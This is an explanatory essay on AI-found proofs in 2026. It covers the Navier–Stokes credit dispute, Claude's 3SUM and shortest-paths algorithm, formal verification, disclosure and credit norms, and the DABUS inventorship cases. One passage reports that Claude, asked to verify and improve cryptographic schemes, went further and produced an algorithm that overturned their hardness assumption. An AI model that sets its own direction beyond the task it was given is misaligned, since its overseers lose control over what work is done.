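Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* traces the proof's strategy to Luis Martínez-Zoroa's 2021 doctoral dissertation and to his adviser, Diego Córdoba of the Institute for Mathematical Sciences in Madrid. Most specialists at the time simulated a promising flow on a computer and then proved that the numerical errors were too small to matter. Martínez-Zoroa and Córdoba worked without computers, combining an infinite sequence of layers, each a well-behaved flow, into a "cascade" that blows up.

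By 2023 they had proved in this way that a version of the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction, has singularities. Each layer needed only a smooth force, but the combined force was rough. The remaining step was to make it smooth, as the prize statement requires. Terence Tao wrote in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term*, posted on his blog What's new on September 7, that mathematicians now widely expected blowup to be possible with a smooth force, and even without any force.

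### A year with Claude and Codex

Tristan Buckmaster, who studies fluid equations at New York University, took up the Madrid program with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. Buckmaster describes the work as a personal collaboration that neither employer took part in. According to Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, the two mathematicians used Claude and OpenAI's Codex extensively. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's mathematics research, says they also admitted using Anthropic's internal models.

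Progress was slow for most of the year, although the pair obtained blowup with a smooth force for flow through porous material. In August they also obtained it for the Euler equations and for the Boussinesq equations, in which temperature differences drive the motion. Their paper *Blowup for the Boussinesq Equations with Smooth Forcing* starts with colder, heavier fluid lying above warmer fluid. Warm fluid that moves up enters colder surroundings, so buoyancy pushes it further up. This instability amplifies the layers of the construction.

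A language model wrote the first proof that Alpöge sent Buckmaster, who called it "the most horrendous I have ever read". Lean confirmed the proof a week after the breakthrough, and Buckmaster and Alpöge planned to spend weeks making it readable. They published early instead, after learning that word of their progress had reached OpenAI.

| 2026 | Buckmaster and Alpöge | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| August 15 | Obtain the Boussinesq and Euler results | |
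| August 22 | Finish the Lean check of Euler | |
| August 28 | | Begins training a new internal model |
| September 1 | | Hears that two Millennium problems have fallen and launches its agents |
| September 3 | Buckmaster writes to a mathematician at OpenAI | Replies the same day, offering computing power |
| September 5 | | Agents reach a proof for Navier–Stokes |
| September 6 | Buckmaster has two calls with OpenAI | Finishes the Lean check |
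| September 7 | Publish their results just before midnight | |
| September 8 | | Publishes its proof about twelve hours later |

Buckmaster apologized for the Euler paper, which he said "can only be described as AI slop".

### What the agents received and what the staff did

The rumor that prompted OpenAI's effort was partly false, since the pair had solved the Euler problem, not Navier–Stokes. OpenAI's staff set their new model to work on every open Millennium problem and a few others. The agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. For Navier–Stokes, some groups of agents received statements A and B, and others received C and D.

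The staff also assigned problems they considered easier. In about 50 hours, nearly 100 agents proved that the Euler equations can blow up with no outside force. The staff then judged Navier–Stokes the most promising target, moved agents to it from the other Millennium problems, and gave them the Euler proof. The staff encouraged groups to try different approaches, and later had Codex collect each group's most useful findings, which they passed on in new prompts. They also switched the agents to a further-trained version of the model during the run. The successful group reached its proof 88 hours after the launch, and GPT-6 Astra needed another 17 hours to write and check it in Lean.

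The agents wrote about 300 billion tokens (the fragments of text in which a model works) across all the problems, including about 130 billion on Navier–Stokes. Mint puts the total at $22.5 million at the price OpenAI charges customers for Astra, which implies a little under $10 million for Navier–Stokes. Bubeck estimated the cost at several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine.

In his first message to Alpöge, Bubeck wrote that the model had found the proof "with very little human input". Buckmaster says this was untrue, because he learned during the calls that a whole team had been at work and had tried several things. OpenAI's later account supports Buckmaster on the amount of steering. But Bubeck says nobody on the team had research-level expertise in fluid dynamics, so they could not have contributed much to the mathematics. Both descriptions can be accurate. In Licklider's terms,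 the staff supplied the initiative, much of the direction and some of the integration, which is much more than Jarred Sumner did when he told Claude to keep going. The agents supplied the mathematical steps. OpenAI describes no run without the later guidance, so it is unknown whether the agents would have succeeded with only the problem statement.

### Three allegations and the replies

According to The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field*, Buckmaster accused OpenAI of seizing on the problem after word of his research spread, and of copying the pair's unusual approach. In his own statement, however, he wrote that he had not seen OpenAI's proof and was accusing nobody. He added that almost nobody else was pursuing the route through a smooth force, and that a model would not reach it within days from the problem statement.

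OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded the point about timing, writing that the company tried the problem because of rumors about Anthropic and was curious whether its own model could do the same. OpenAI denies copying. It says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before publication, that the proofs differ significantly, and that its Euler result has no outside force while the pair's has one.

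The similarity has an innocent explanation. The work of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa was public, the agents could read a stored copy of the internet, and two of the four official statements allow a force. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) notes that OpenAI's paper cites the two men and Fan Zheng, whose strategy it closely resembles. An agent looking for ways to prove statement C would probably have found their work.

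The rumor had some value even without details. If an attempt costs $10 million, and a company raises its estimated chance of success from 2% to 20% after hearing that someone has succeeded, the expected cost of a success falls from $500 million to $50 million. Mathematicians don't customarily cite rumors, but OpenAI acknowledged this one.

The second allegation concerns the pair's drafts, which they had put into Codex throughout the project. Buckmaster asked OpenAI whether its model had trained on those sessions or had access to them. He says he heard that the model did not look up user data, but that his question about training went unanswered. In its announcement, OpenAI said it had accessed no specific user data. It also said that data derived from the pair's usage, with identifying details removed, was unlikely to have helped improve its models, but that it could not rule this out.

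Such a path exists for some customers. Clubic's *OpenAI accusé d'avoir doublé des chercheurs sur un problème mathématique hors norme* reports that, by default, OpenAI trains on what people type into individual ChatGPT and Codex accounts but not business accounts, and that individual users can opt out. The dates also allow it, since OpenAI began training the new model thirteen days after the pair's breakthrough. TNW's *OpenAI's Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit* lists what would settle the question: which products and plans the two used, whether OpenAI could have trained on that data, and the agents' logs.

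The third allegation is that Bubeck wanted Alpöge's name removed. Buckmaster says Bubeck stated this twice and complained that Alpöge's job at Anthropic made everything harder. He says OpenAI proposed either that he and Alpöge post their Euler result a day before OpenAI posted its proof, or that he alone write a paper presenting OpenAI's result and acknowledging the model. He declined both. Bubeck replies that he never asked to remove Alpöge as an author of Alpöge's own work. He says they were discussing a rewrite of OpenAI's proof with Buckmaster as lead author, and that he thought it inappropriate for an Anthropic employee to be an author of OpenAI's work.

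Both versions connect the remark to a paper on OpenAI's proof, so they are closer than the headlines suggest. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career* instead reports that the dispute concerned the paper the pair were preparing. If Bubeck is right about which paper he meant, excluding a competitor's employee was ordinary corporate caution. If he meant the pair's own paper, he was asking one author to deny another credit for work already done.

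Buckmaster also says that when he threatened to go public, Bubeck asked why he would ruin his career. Bubeck admits he asked this and has apologized, and he says he took the question back at once. Altman defended his team's conduct as honest and generous. No independent inquiry has examined either account of these private calls.

### What has been settled since

The two sides agree that Buckmaster and Alpöge were first to the result for the Euler equations with a force, while the Navier–Stokes result with a force is OpenAI's. OpenAI previously hedged about whether the drafts influenced its system, but now denies it. According to Hindustan Times, the company says it found that nothing Buckmaster typed into Codex could have affected the system, even through training. This answers the question he said went unanswered in September, though the finding comes from OpenAI's own internal investigation.

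On September 11 the Clay Mathematics Institute said the problem had apparently been settled and promised an unhurried review. The institute will consider an award only after a solution has been in print for at least two years and mathematicians have generally accepted it. OpenAI has said it does not intend to claim the prize money.

On November 20, Buckmaster and Alpöge followed with a 79-page paper on a fluid that blows up without an external force. According to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, they have not yet released a numerical data file that the argument depends on, so other mathematicians cannot check all of it.

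### How mathematicians responded

Mathematicians had begun writing rules for such cases before this one arose. Columbia News' *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI* describes a week-long meeting in Leiden where 60 people from 10 countries, including philosophers and social scientists, discussed AI in mathematics. Sixteen of them started drafting the Leiden Declaration, which they released on June 2, 2026, after eight months of consultation. The International Mathematical Union has endorsed it.

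Two of the five threats the declaration names bear directly on the September dispute. Leiden University (2026) summarizes them as results that do not cite the human work behind them, and dependence on proprietary AI and expensive computing that only some researchers can access. The European Mathematical Society celebrated OpenAI's proof but raised the same concern about access, because mathematicians outside the company could not use the model.

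Math Scholar's *Mathematicians address artificial intelligence* (2026) lists eleven recommendations for individual researchers, including disclosing the use of tools, attributing ideas properly, taking responsibility for correctness, affirming "the humanity of authorship" and considering carefully which tools to use. Buckmaster and Alpöge disclosed their tools and attributed ideas properly, though they might now think harder about which tools to use. OpenAI's paper cites its predecessors but lists a company as its author, which fits badly with the recommendation on human authorship.

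An open letter, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, appeared on September 11. All 25 of its original signatories hold the Fields Medal, the highest honor in mathematics, from Pierre Deligne, who won in 1978, to Yu Deng, who won in 2026. Tao (2026), one of the 25, invited others to sign. Howlett notes in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion* that Tao had appeared in a promotional video for OpenAI only months earlier.

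According to the letter, solving problems is a means to understanding, and companies that use famous problems to advertise their models pursue solutions without the understanding. Rushed announcements leave no time to isolate the new ideas or cite earlier work, and ideas that nobody takes up never become part of mathematics. Buckmaster and Alpöge's Euler paper illustrates the lack of time, because competition led them to offer an apology instead of the weeks of rewriting they had planned.

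One answer is that understanding can come after the proof. Frank Calegari, a number theorist at the University of Chicago, said of Alpöge's later proof of the Riemann hypothesis that work on the problem could now begin. This depends on mathematicians wanting to explain a proof after someone else has received the prize and the publicity, and the letter's signatories doubt that mathematicians always will.

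As concessions, OpenAI withdrew its sponsorship of a mathematics event at Caltech and helped set up an independent advisory group of mathematicians. In early October the group issued guidelines for publishing AI-generated results, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*. When OpenAI released 722 more papers days later, it said it had followed the group's advice except for the request that companies stop testing advanced mathematical problems on proprietary models, which it said it needed to continue doing.

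### Five claims to credit

Credit for the proof could go to any of five parties: the model, OpenAI as its maker, the staff who directed the agents, the mathematicians who devised the approach, and the users whose drafts may have been used to train the model.

Only the model's claim to credit depends on its being more than a tool. By Qi's standard the agents earned authorship, since a graduate student who found a way to keep the force smooth would certainly have earned it. If the model is a tool, the credit should go to whoever used it, as an astronomer rather than her telescope gets credit for discovering a new moon. But an astronomer can usually say what she saw and why it matters, while Bubeck says his team could not contribute meaningfully to the mathematics. So if the model is a tool, the staff have a strong claim to credit for choosing the target and managing the search, but a weak claim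 to the idea. Calegari suggests a fitting kind of credit for such cases when he describes Alpöge, in an image borrowed from Daniel Litt, as having found the book with the right proof in a library of every possible book, without having written it.

Before he knew exactly what the pair had proved, Bubeck offered them all the academic accolades for the result. Altman says OpenAI was also willing to suggest that they receive the prize. OpenAI could not have given away a human colleague's credit without asking her, but it treated the credit for this proof as its own to give, even though it presented the proof as its model's work.

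If the model were only a tool, making it would give OpenAI no more claim to authorship than a telescope manufacturer has to a paper in astronomy. OpenAI would still have a claim as the employer of the staff and the owner of the computers, and it could take full credit for building such a model. It seems to care most about that credit, since it said its goal in publishing was to report the progress of its models.

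Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's claim to credit doesn't depend on who or what completed the cascade, because they had the idea of building it. Fefferman told Quanta Magazine that they were the heroes of the story, and Buckmaster thinks Martínez-Zoroa deserves a Fields Medal. Prize-givers often handle such claims badly. According to ERR's *Matemaatika kuulsaimaid miljonipreemiaid ei taha mitte keegi*, Grigori Perelman, the only person to have won a Millennium Prize, refused the money partly because the institute had not also honored Richard Hamilton, whose work he had relied on.

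Users' claim to credit is the least familiar and the hardest to establish. Training software adjusts a model's parameters slightly after each batch of text but keeps no record of which sentence made a later answer possible, so the model cannot cite a user's draft as a colleague could cite a conversation. A doctoral student who signed the Leiden Declaration commented on its website that training often makes proper attribution impossible. Rodrigo Ochigame, who took part in the declaration, told Scientific American that companies use the work of mathematicians who never agreed to contribute to AI.

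What the model owes most users is like what a student owes her many teachers, who deserve thanks but not a place on her papers. A draft on the very problem the model goes on to solve is different. If the draft supplied a step, its writer has a right to some credit, whether the model is a tool or a colleague. Suppose a laboratory's electronic notebook leaked one group's drafts to another group, which used them without knowing where they came from. The notebook would get no credit, but the first group would still have a right to some. If the model is instead a kind of colleague, it resembles a referee who absorbs an idea from a manuscript and later sincerely proposes it as her own. The manuscript's writer would have the same right. Nobody has shown that a leak happened in the Navier–Stokes dispute, and OpenAI, which holds the records that could show it, denies that one did.

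Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) presents this as a question of whether researchers in any field can trust AI companies' tools with unpublished work. A business account, or a setting that stops OpenAI from training on what a user types, offers some protection. But neither stops a rumor from spreading, and neither would have given Buckmaster access to the model that solved Navier–Stokes, which OpenAI had not released.

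## The 3SUM proof, found by a model and rewritten by two researchers

In the Navier–Stokes dispute, the two specialists outside OpenAI heard about its proof only days before publication. Anthropic took longer with an algorithm found by its model Claude, which it sent to two experts at Columbia University and MIT in September 2026. In *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026) simplified the algorithm, worked out its consequences and recorded who had done what. The result disproves two assumptions that computer scientists had relied on for decades.

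### Three numbers that add to zero

The 3SUM problem is to decide whether a list contains three numbers that add up to zero. The list −8, −4, 1, 2, 6, 9 does, because −8 + 2 + 6 = 0. Trying every triple takes roughly n³ steps for a list of n numbers. Students learn a faster method, which sorts the list and takes each number in turn. For −8, it looks for two others that add to 8, starting with the smallest and the largest that remain. The sum −4 + 9 = 5 is too small, and −4 already has the largest possible partner, so the method discards −4. Next, 1 + 9 = 10 is too large, so it discards 9. Then 1 + 6 = 7 is too small, so it discards 1, and 2 + 6 = 8 is right. Every failed attempt removes a number, so each pass takes at most about n steps, and n passes take about n².

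The all-pairs shortest paths problem is to find the shortest distance between each pair of towns on a map. The textbook method tries each town as a stopover for every pair. If the road from A to C is 9 kilometers long, but A to B is 5 and B to C is 2, going through B cuts the distance to 7. With n possible stopovers and about n² pairs, this takes about n³ steps.

People had found only small savings on either method, so computer scientists assumed that no algorithm could lower the exponents 2 and 3. They then used reductions, which turn one problem into another, to extend this assumption to other problems. If 3SUM can be quickly turned into another problem, a fast method for that problem would also solve 3SUM quickly, so the difficulty of 3SUM counted as evidence that the other problem was hard too. As late as February 2026, Kirkpatrick, Kuszmaul, Vassilevska Williams and colleagues called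 the limit a "long-standing barrier" in *Preprocessed 3SUM for Unknown Universes with Subquadratic Space*.

The new algorithms take about n^1.9992 steps for 3SUM and n^2.9995 for shortest paths. On a million numbers, n^1.9992 is about 1% less than n². Halving the count would take a list of about 10^376 numbers, and these formulas leave out constant multipliers that Alman and Vassilevska Williams call enormous, so nobody will run the algorithms to save time. Their importance is theoretical, because the same reductions now give faster algorithms for many other problems, such as filling a knapsack with the most valuable items or comparing the folded shapes of RNA molecules. Other problems have lost the evidence that they are hard but still have no faster algorithm. For example, it is again an open question whether a program can find three points on a line among n points in much less than n²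 steps.

### How the algorithm saves work

The central step is a faster way to fill in selected entries of a table. Suppose a website has N users and D clubs, and we want to know how many clubs certain pairs of users have in common. Checking one pair takes D steps, while fast matrix multiplication can fill in the table for all N² pairs in about N² steps. With 100 clubs and one pair in ten to check, going pair by pair takes 10N² steps, filling in the whole table takes about N², and the new algorithm takes roughly N²/D^0.063, or about 0.75N², ignoring constants. However, the theorem requires N to be at least D^18, which is 10^36 here, far more users than any real website has.

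*A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP* (Karingula and Lovett, 2026) gives the clearest explanation of the saving. It starts from a table with only two clubs, where each entry is normally the sum of two products. Karingula and Lovett instead compute a shared pool of products, then recover each entry by adding six products from the pool and subtracting one that belongs to that entry alone. Each product in the pool is used in k entries, so the pool holds only 6/k products per entry. With k = 81, the total is 1 + 6/81, or about 1.07 multiplications per entry instead of 2. Applying the rule to blocks within blocks compounds the saving, and the algorithm skips any product that isn't used in a requested entry.

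Don Coppersmith published the multiplication method in 1982, using an identity that Arnold Schönhage had found a year earlier. Claude traced which of the method's operations are needed to compute the requested entries and showed that there are surprisingly few. Alman and Vassilevska Williams, who have both worked on the fastest known matrix multiplication algorithms, had tried the same approach with other identities and failed.

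### Who did what

An Anthropic employee asked an internal research model, a version of Claude, to work on open problems in the theory of cryptography. Some proposed cryptographic schemes are secure only if it is hard, on typical inputs, to find k points in a network whose connections to each other have weights that add up to zero. The employee asked Claude to verify and improve these schemes. Claude instead developed an algorithm that speeds up the search, first for typical inputs and then for all inputs. It wrote 16 million tokens without human input, about one eight-thousandth of what OpenAI's agents used on Navier–Stokes.

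So no person chose 3SUM, though a person did choose the starting point. Claude stayed within its task in the sense that attacking the assumption behind a scheme is a reasonable way to verify it, but the employee did not direct it to an algorithm that overturned the assumption. The idea also passes the test for decisiveness, since the result depended on it and two leading specialists had looked nearby without finding it.

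The main algorithm in the published paper is essentially Claude's, with a different presentation and different numerical settings. Claude had also found its own way to apply this algorithm to a problem about weighted triangles, which covers both 3SUM and shortest paths. Alman and Vassilevska Williams used published reductions instead, because these were sufficient and showed how much of the work earlier researchers had already done. They added a version of the algorithm that prepares the data in advance and then answers questions about single entries, and used it to disprove parts of three more conjectures.

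They also gave up some speed to make the paper easier to follow. With Claude, they had produced algorithms with slightly better exponents, but they left them out because they were too complicated. A footnote explains how shortest paths could keep all of the saving from the triangle problem instead of a third of it. The central section avoids the specialist language of tensors so that nonexperts can read it.

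Alman and Vassilevska Williams are the only authors. They write in the abstract that Claude discovered the algorithm, and they give the history in a section before the references. There they disclose that Anthropic offered them compensation, bound them to confidentiality and gave them access to the public version of Claude, which they used for help with writing, figures and checking details. They take full responsibility for the paper.

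### Finding, checking and understanding

A mathematician who proves a theorem usually finds, checks and comes to understand the argument over the same months. Here different parties did these jobs at different times. Claude found the algorithm, two researchers then worked to understand it, and an Anthropic model wrote the main results in Lean only after the researchers had finished the paper. The Lean code covers the integer versions of 3SUM and shortest paths. It does not cover the version that prepares data in advance, which the researchers devised themselves, so that part depends on traditional checking.

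| Proof | Who found it | Who checked it | Who could explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3SUM and shortest paths | Claude | Two specialists, then Lean for the main results | The same specialists, and soon others |
| Riemann hypothesis | Claude and Levent Alpöge | Lean and its community | Nobody in full at the time of release |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | Andrew Wiles and others, by 1995 | Journal referees, then Lean in 2026 | Specialists, for three decades |

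The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is the extreme case. According to The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, Alpöge's attempt at a readable version passed 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said that mathematics asks why something is true and that the proof does not answer this at all. Terence Tao was more patient and said there is at least a human author to consult.

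A proof can be checked without being understood, because "proof" has two meanings. In *Can AI truly prove anything?*, Nesterov (2026) cites David Hilbert's definition of a proof as a list of formal statements, each an axiom or a logical consequence of earlier ones. Mathematicians adopted this as their official standard, but Nesterov knows of nobody who submitted a paper written that way. In practice, they wrote arguments to convince and inform other people. Lean checks proofs in Hilbert's sense, so a 17-million-line proof can meet that standard while teaching its readers almost nothing.

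William Thurston, who won the Fields Medal in 1982, argued in his 1994 essay *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* that the purpose of mathematics is to advance human understanding, and that counting theorems doesn't measure this. His example was the four-color theorem, that four colors are enough to color any map so that neighboring regions differ. Two mathematicians proved it in 1976 with a huge computer calculation. Thurston thought their colleagues mostly believed the proof but were unhappy because they wanted one that a person could understand.

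András Juhász, a mathematician at Oxford, disagrees with people who now use such arguments to keep AI away from open problems. In Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), he writes that research should enlarge public knowledge and understanding, whoever makes the discoveries. He argues that nobody would accept it if cancer researchers valued the experience of running experiments so much that they refused a cure AI could find in weeks. He thinks the same reasoning applies to mathematical problems if they matter to the public, and if they don't, it is hard to say why anybody should pay for work on them.

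Juhász has the stronger argument about bans, but the comparison with a cure is inexact. A drug can work even if doctors don't know how it works. The 3SUM algorithm would be slower than the textbook method on any real list, so its value lies in the technique and in what it reveals about other problems. Researchers would have learned little from a one-line announcement that 3SUM takes fewer than n² steps, except that their assumption was false. Juhász partly allows for this, because his argument relies on AI producing proofs that people can read. Alman and Vassilevska Williams met that condition for 3SUM, but the Riemann proof did not meet it when it was released.

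Karingula and Lovett posted a simplified proof, with weaker exponents, on October 14, less than two weeks after the original, which shows how quickly understanding can grow once a result is readable. They also relied on AI. One of their companies, Agentin AI, used a swarm of AI agents to look for simplifications, and the two men directed the investigation and refined the proof with ChatGPT and Codex. They credit the central idea to Alman and Vassilevska Williams, who had credited it to Claude. Citing the paper that published an idea is normal practice, but here it meant that Claude's name was lost after one citation.

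### Formalizing what people already know

The division of labor was reversed for Fermat's Last Theorem, the theorem that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. People had supplied all the ideas by 1995, and AI agents later wrote out every step in a form a computer could check. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* dates this work to August 7–17, 2026. Dozens of agents did it under one researcher. The finished proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms and has no gaps.

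Here the AI automated much skilled labor without contributing the ideas that made the theorem famous. Nobody seriously doubted Wiles's proof, so formalizing it added little certainty directly. Formalization matters more when people can't finish checking a proof themselves. The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask* describes Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres. The proof combined hundreds of pages of argument with long calculations, and after years of review the referees could not certify it as a whole. Hales then set out to have a computer check it.

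Such cases are becoming common because AI finds proofs faster than anyone reads them. In October OpenAI gave its agents about 4,000 open problems and released solutions to 372. The solved problems include 90 of the 500 that Proof of Atlas ranks highest in mathematics, as Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026). The agents mostly worked from a single prompt and used about three hours' worth of computing per solution. It was still reasonable to ask whether AI was solving famous problems that happened to be easier for it. In a comment quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of AI, says he thinks the November proof is different because people had named that problem in advance as a warning sign.

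Most of OpenAI's October results came without a complete machine check. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reports that only 127 of the 372 solutions had code for a proof checker and that many of the papers run to more than 100 pages. Three manuscripts have since been removed, all from the group without Lean proofs, according to Mowshowitz. Even a valid Lean proof can fail to solve the original problem if the problem was mistranslated into Lean. Tom's Guide's *AI agents reportedly solved more than 2,600 math problems in a weekend* describes Left to Solve, a website that lets anyone point an agent at an open problem. The site's activity page lists several such proofs.

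### How many mathematicians use AI

De Bie (2026), in *On AI statements in mathematics papers*, tried to find out how far AI has entered ordinary mathematical work. He opened every new paper in two sections of the preprint server arXiv, classical analysis and representation theory, from September 14 to 18. Of the 152 papers:

- 85 (56%) had no statement about AI;
- 53 (35%) reported using it for the mathematics;
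- 8 (5%) reported using it only for such things as language, typesetting or figures;
- 6 (4%) stated that the researchers had used none.

De Bie thinks the real share is probably more than a third. If none of the papers without a statement relied on AI for mathematics, the share is 35%, and if all of them did, it is 91%. Among the 67 papers with a statement it is 79%, but people who used AI heavily may have been more likely to mention it. De Bie also wrote to every paper's authors, and several of the 33 who replied promised to add a statement. He recommends saying which model did what in which part, and disclosing any money or early access from an AI company. Alman and Vassilevska Williams do nearly all of this, but they identify the model that made the discovery only as internal.

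### Crediting people for what AI cannot reproduce

Qi Guo of Renmin University in Beijing doubts that anyone can detect undisclosed AI use from a paper's prose, so in *Evaluating mathematical merit* (2026) he proposes a rule that does not depend on researchers being honest about it. He would judge a paper's human contribution by subtracting everything that standard AI tools can reproduce, even if a person did it by hand. Credit would go to what remains, such as choosing the problem, making the decisive observation, creating concepts, organizing a theory and taking responsibility for it.

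The 3SUM paper is a hard test for Guo's rule because its decisive observation came from an unreleased model. If the standard tools of September could not have made that observation, Guo's subtraction would not remove it, and people would get the most credit for the one part that no person contributed. Guo could fix the rule by also subtracting whatever AI actually did, but evaluators would then need honest disclosure, which the rule was meant to make unnecessary.

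After that repair, the exposition, the choice of reductions, the added results and responsibility for the whole would still belong to the two researchers, though even some of these are uncertain. Karingula and Lovett found a simpler proof with widely available tools, so perhaps such tools could have produced the first simplification too. But Karingula and Lovett started from a clear published paper and had considerable expertise. Someone could settle the question by giving a standard model the algorithm as Claude left it and asking for a paper that a nonexpert could follow.

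The baseline also changes over time. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* reports that after Astra proved the existence of non-sofic groups, a long-sought kind of algebraic object, two public models proved it in ordinary chats. Publishing a result may make it reproducible, because people then know the problem is solvable and where to direct a model. Guo would have to fix the baseline at the date of the work, as patent examiners do when they judge whether an invention was obvious.

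Guo compares AI to high-speed rail, which carries a mathematician further but does not choose the destination. The comparison suits the Fermat project but not the 3SUM case, where the user asked for cryptography and the model itself chose to work on one of the best-known open problems in algorithms.

### A record that lasted three days

Guo's rule would be hardest on beginners, whose first results are often within reach of a standard model. The experience of Julia Stadlmann, who studies gaps between prime numbers, suggests how this may feel. Mathematicians believe that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by exactly 2, but have proved only that some gap no larger than a fixed bound occurs infinitely often. Yitang Zhang set the first bound, 70 million, in 2013, and others had lowered it to 246 by 2014. According to Chip.pl's *Człowiek ustanowił rekord, a komputer przebił go w kilka dni*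 (2026), Stadlmann spent about two years combining earlier techniques to lower the bound to 240. She published at the end of August 2026, partly because she had heard that OpenAI might be working on something similar.

Within three days, researchers at the company Axiom Math put Stadlmann's ideas into their automated proving system and reached a bound of 212, close to what mathematicians think she could have reached with more time and computing power. OpenAI then reached 186 with GPT-6 Astra. On September 4 the same model, prompted by the mathematician Romyar Sharifi, produced *Prime gaps at most 182* (2026). The mathematician who posts as theHigherGeometer (2026) pointed out that Stadlmann had worked without AI, and that her improvement was small because the technique was the real novelty. Guo's rule would probably be fair to her, since it would subtract the numbers and keep the technique.

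Mint reports that Tao was relieved she had published before the problem was "contaminated", but feared for the future of his discipline. If she had waited a few weeks for a better number, 240 would not have been a record. The Indian Express reports that in an October lecture at Caltech, Tao called further "blind optimization of problem-solving alone" harmful to mathematics. The open letter he signed in September made a similar complaint.

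When AI solves their problems first, beginners lose training as well as credit. A doctoral student who spends two years on a problem learns which approaches fail and why, and that knowledge is useful later. Alman and Vassilevska Williams could see what was special about Schönhage's identity because they had already tried others that did not work. If AI disappeared tomorrow, the 3SUM algorithm would survive in print, unlike the abilities that consultants lost when they no longer had AI. But mathematics would still need people who can extend the algorithm, and they learn to do that through the kind of work that Claude did here.

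Students can practice on solved problems, but they know that an exercise has an answer, and a researcher has to learn to work without that guarantee. A student who reproves a known theorem also has little to show a hiring committee, despite having learned something. Thurston described how, in the 1970s, he proved so many theorems about foliations, which divide a space into layers, that mathematicians began advising one another to stay away from the subject, although he thought plenty of work remained.

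Bumiller, in *Why one of the world's greatest mathematicians is on a 'war footing'*, reports that Tao and others want universities to train mathematicians differently, with more attention to people and tougher oral examinations. An examiner can ask a student why an approach failed, which a finished proof doesn't show. These changes would protect students' learning but not the supply of problems for them to work on. Alman and Vassilevska Williams end their paper with questions that would once have made good thesis topics, such as which reductions could keep more of the saving and whether other identities could replace Schönhage's. A student who works on one now competes with people who can use a large number of agents on it, as Karingula and Lovett did to simplify the proof.

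## Whether an AI can be an author or an inventor

In the 3SUM case, Claude's name dropped out after one citation, although nobody had decided that it should. Patent offices and journals do have to decide, because their forms have a space for names. Nearly all of them refuse to list AI, but for different reasons. Courts have mostly asked what a statute means by "inventor", while journal editors ask who will take responsibility for the paper.

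### DABUS in court

Stephen Thaler, an American physicist and computer scientist, says his AI system DABUS came up with two products on its own. R&D World's *When AI does the inventing, the patent system doesn't want to know* describes them as a food container whose fractal surface helps with insulation and stacking, and a flashing light that attracts attention in an emergency. Starting in 2018, Thaler applied for patents in many countries and named DABUS as the inventor. He argued that he had not contributed to the ideas, so naming himself would be a false statement to the government.

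The leading US decision is *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), in which the Federal Circuit, the appeals court that handles patent cases, ruled that an inventor must be human. The judges relied only on the wording of the law and declined to discuss the nature of invention. The law defines an inventor as an "individual", which ordinarily means a human being, and uses the pronouns "himself or herself", never "itself". Inventors must also swear that they believe they made the invention. Thaler had signed this statement on behalf of his AI system, DABUS, but the judges found nothing in the record showing that an AI could hold beliefs. They added that the case did not concern inventions people make with AI's help.

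The UK Supreme Court came to the same conclusion in *Thaler v Comptroller-General of Patents, Designs and Trade Marks* (2023). Thaler also argued that even if DABUS could not be an inventor, he was entitled to the patents because he owned DABUS, much as a farmer who owns a cow owns her calf. The court rejected this argument, saying that an invention is not a physical thing that can pass to a machine's owner in this way.

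Neither country's patent office challenged Thaler's account of the facts, so nobody tested whether DABUS had worked alone. The rulings therefore establish only that current law does not recognize an AI as an inventor, and are poor evidence about whether an AI can invent.

One court sided with Thaler. In July 2021 Jonathan Beach, a federal judge in Australia, reasoned that "inventor" is a word like "dishwasher", which can mean a person or a thing that does the job. An appeal court reversed his decision in April 2022. South Africa granted the patent without examining its substance. According to R&D World, Germany's Federal Patent Court accepted a compromise in which the form named Thaler, "who prompted the artificial intelligence DABUS to create the invention". In June 2025 a Swiss court indicated that a person who supplied training data, influenced the AI's processing and recognized that the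 output was patentable could be named as the inventor.

Two more courts turned Thaler down in the same week of March 2026. The Japan News' *AI Can't Be Listed as Inventor on Patent Applications* (2026) reports that Japan's Supreme Court dismissed his appeal. One of the lower courts had said that the law did not anticipate such rapid progress in AI, and that patents for AI's own inventions needed wider discussion. Mondaq's *The Final Word?* explains that the US Supreme Court declined to hear his parallel copyright case, about a picture he says his AI made.

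### What it means to conceive an invention

Unlike Thaler, most researchers who use AI want to name themselves as inventors. In the United States they may do so only if they conceived the invention, meaning that they formed in their own minds "a definite and permanent idea of the complete and operative invention". The idea must be clear enough that a person of ordinary skill could carry it out without extensive research. A general goal or a research plan is not enough.

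In *AI Is Inventing Molecules*, the patent lawyers Goldstein and Holman (2026) review how judges have applied this test to drugs. Scientists at Burroughs Wellcome had the idea of treating HIV with the compound AZT before they knew whether it would work in people. Government researchers then confirmed that AZT acted against the virus. The judges held that only the company's scientists were inventors, because an idea can be complete before anyone knows whether it works, and testing it does not make the tester an inventor. In another case, the patent office's appeal board held that merely proposing a problem does not necessarily make someone an inventor either.

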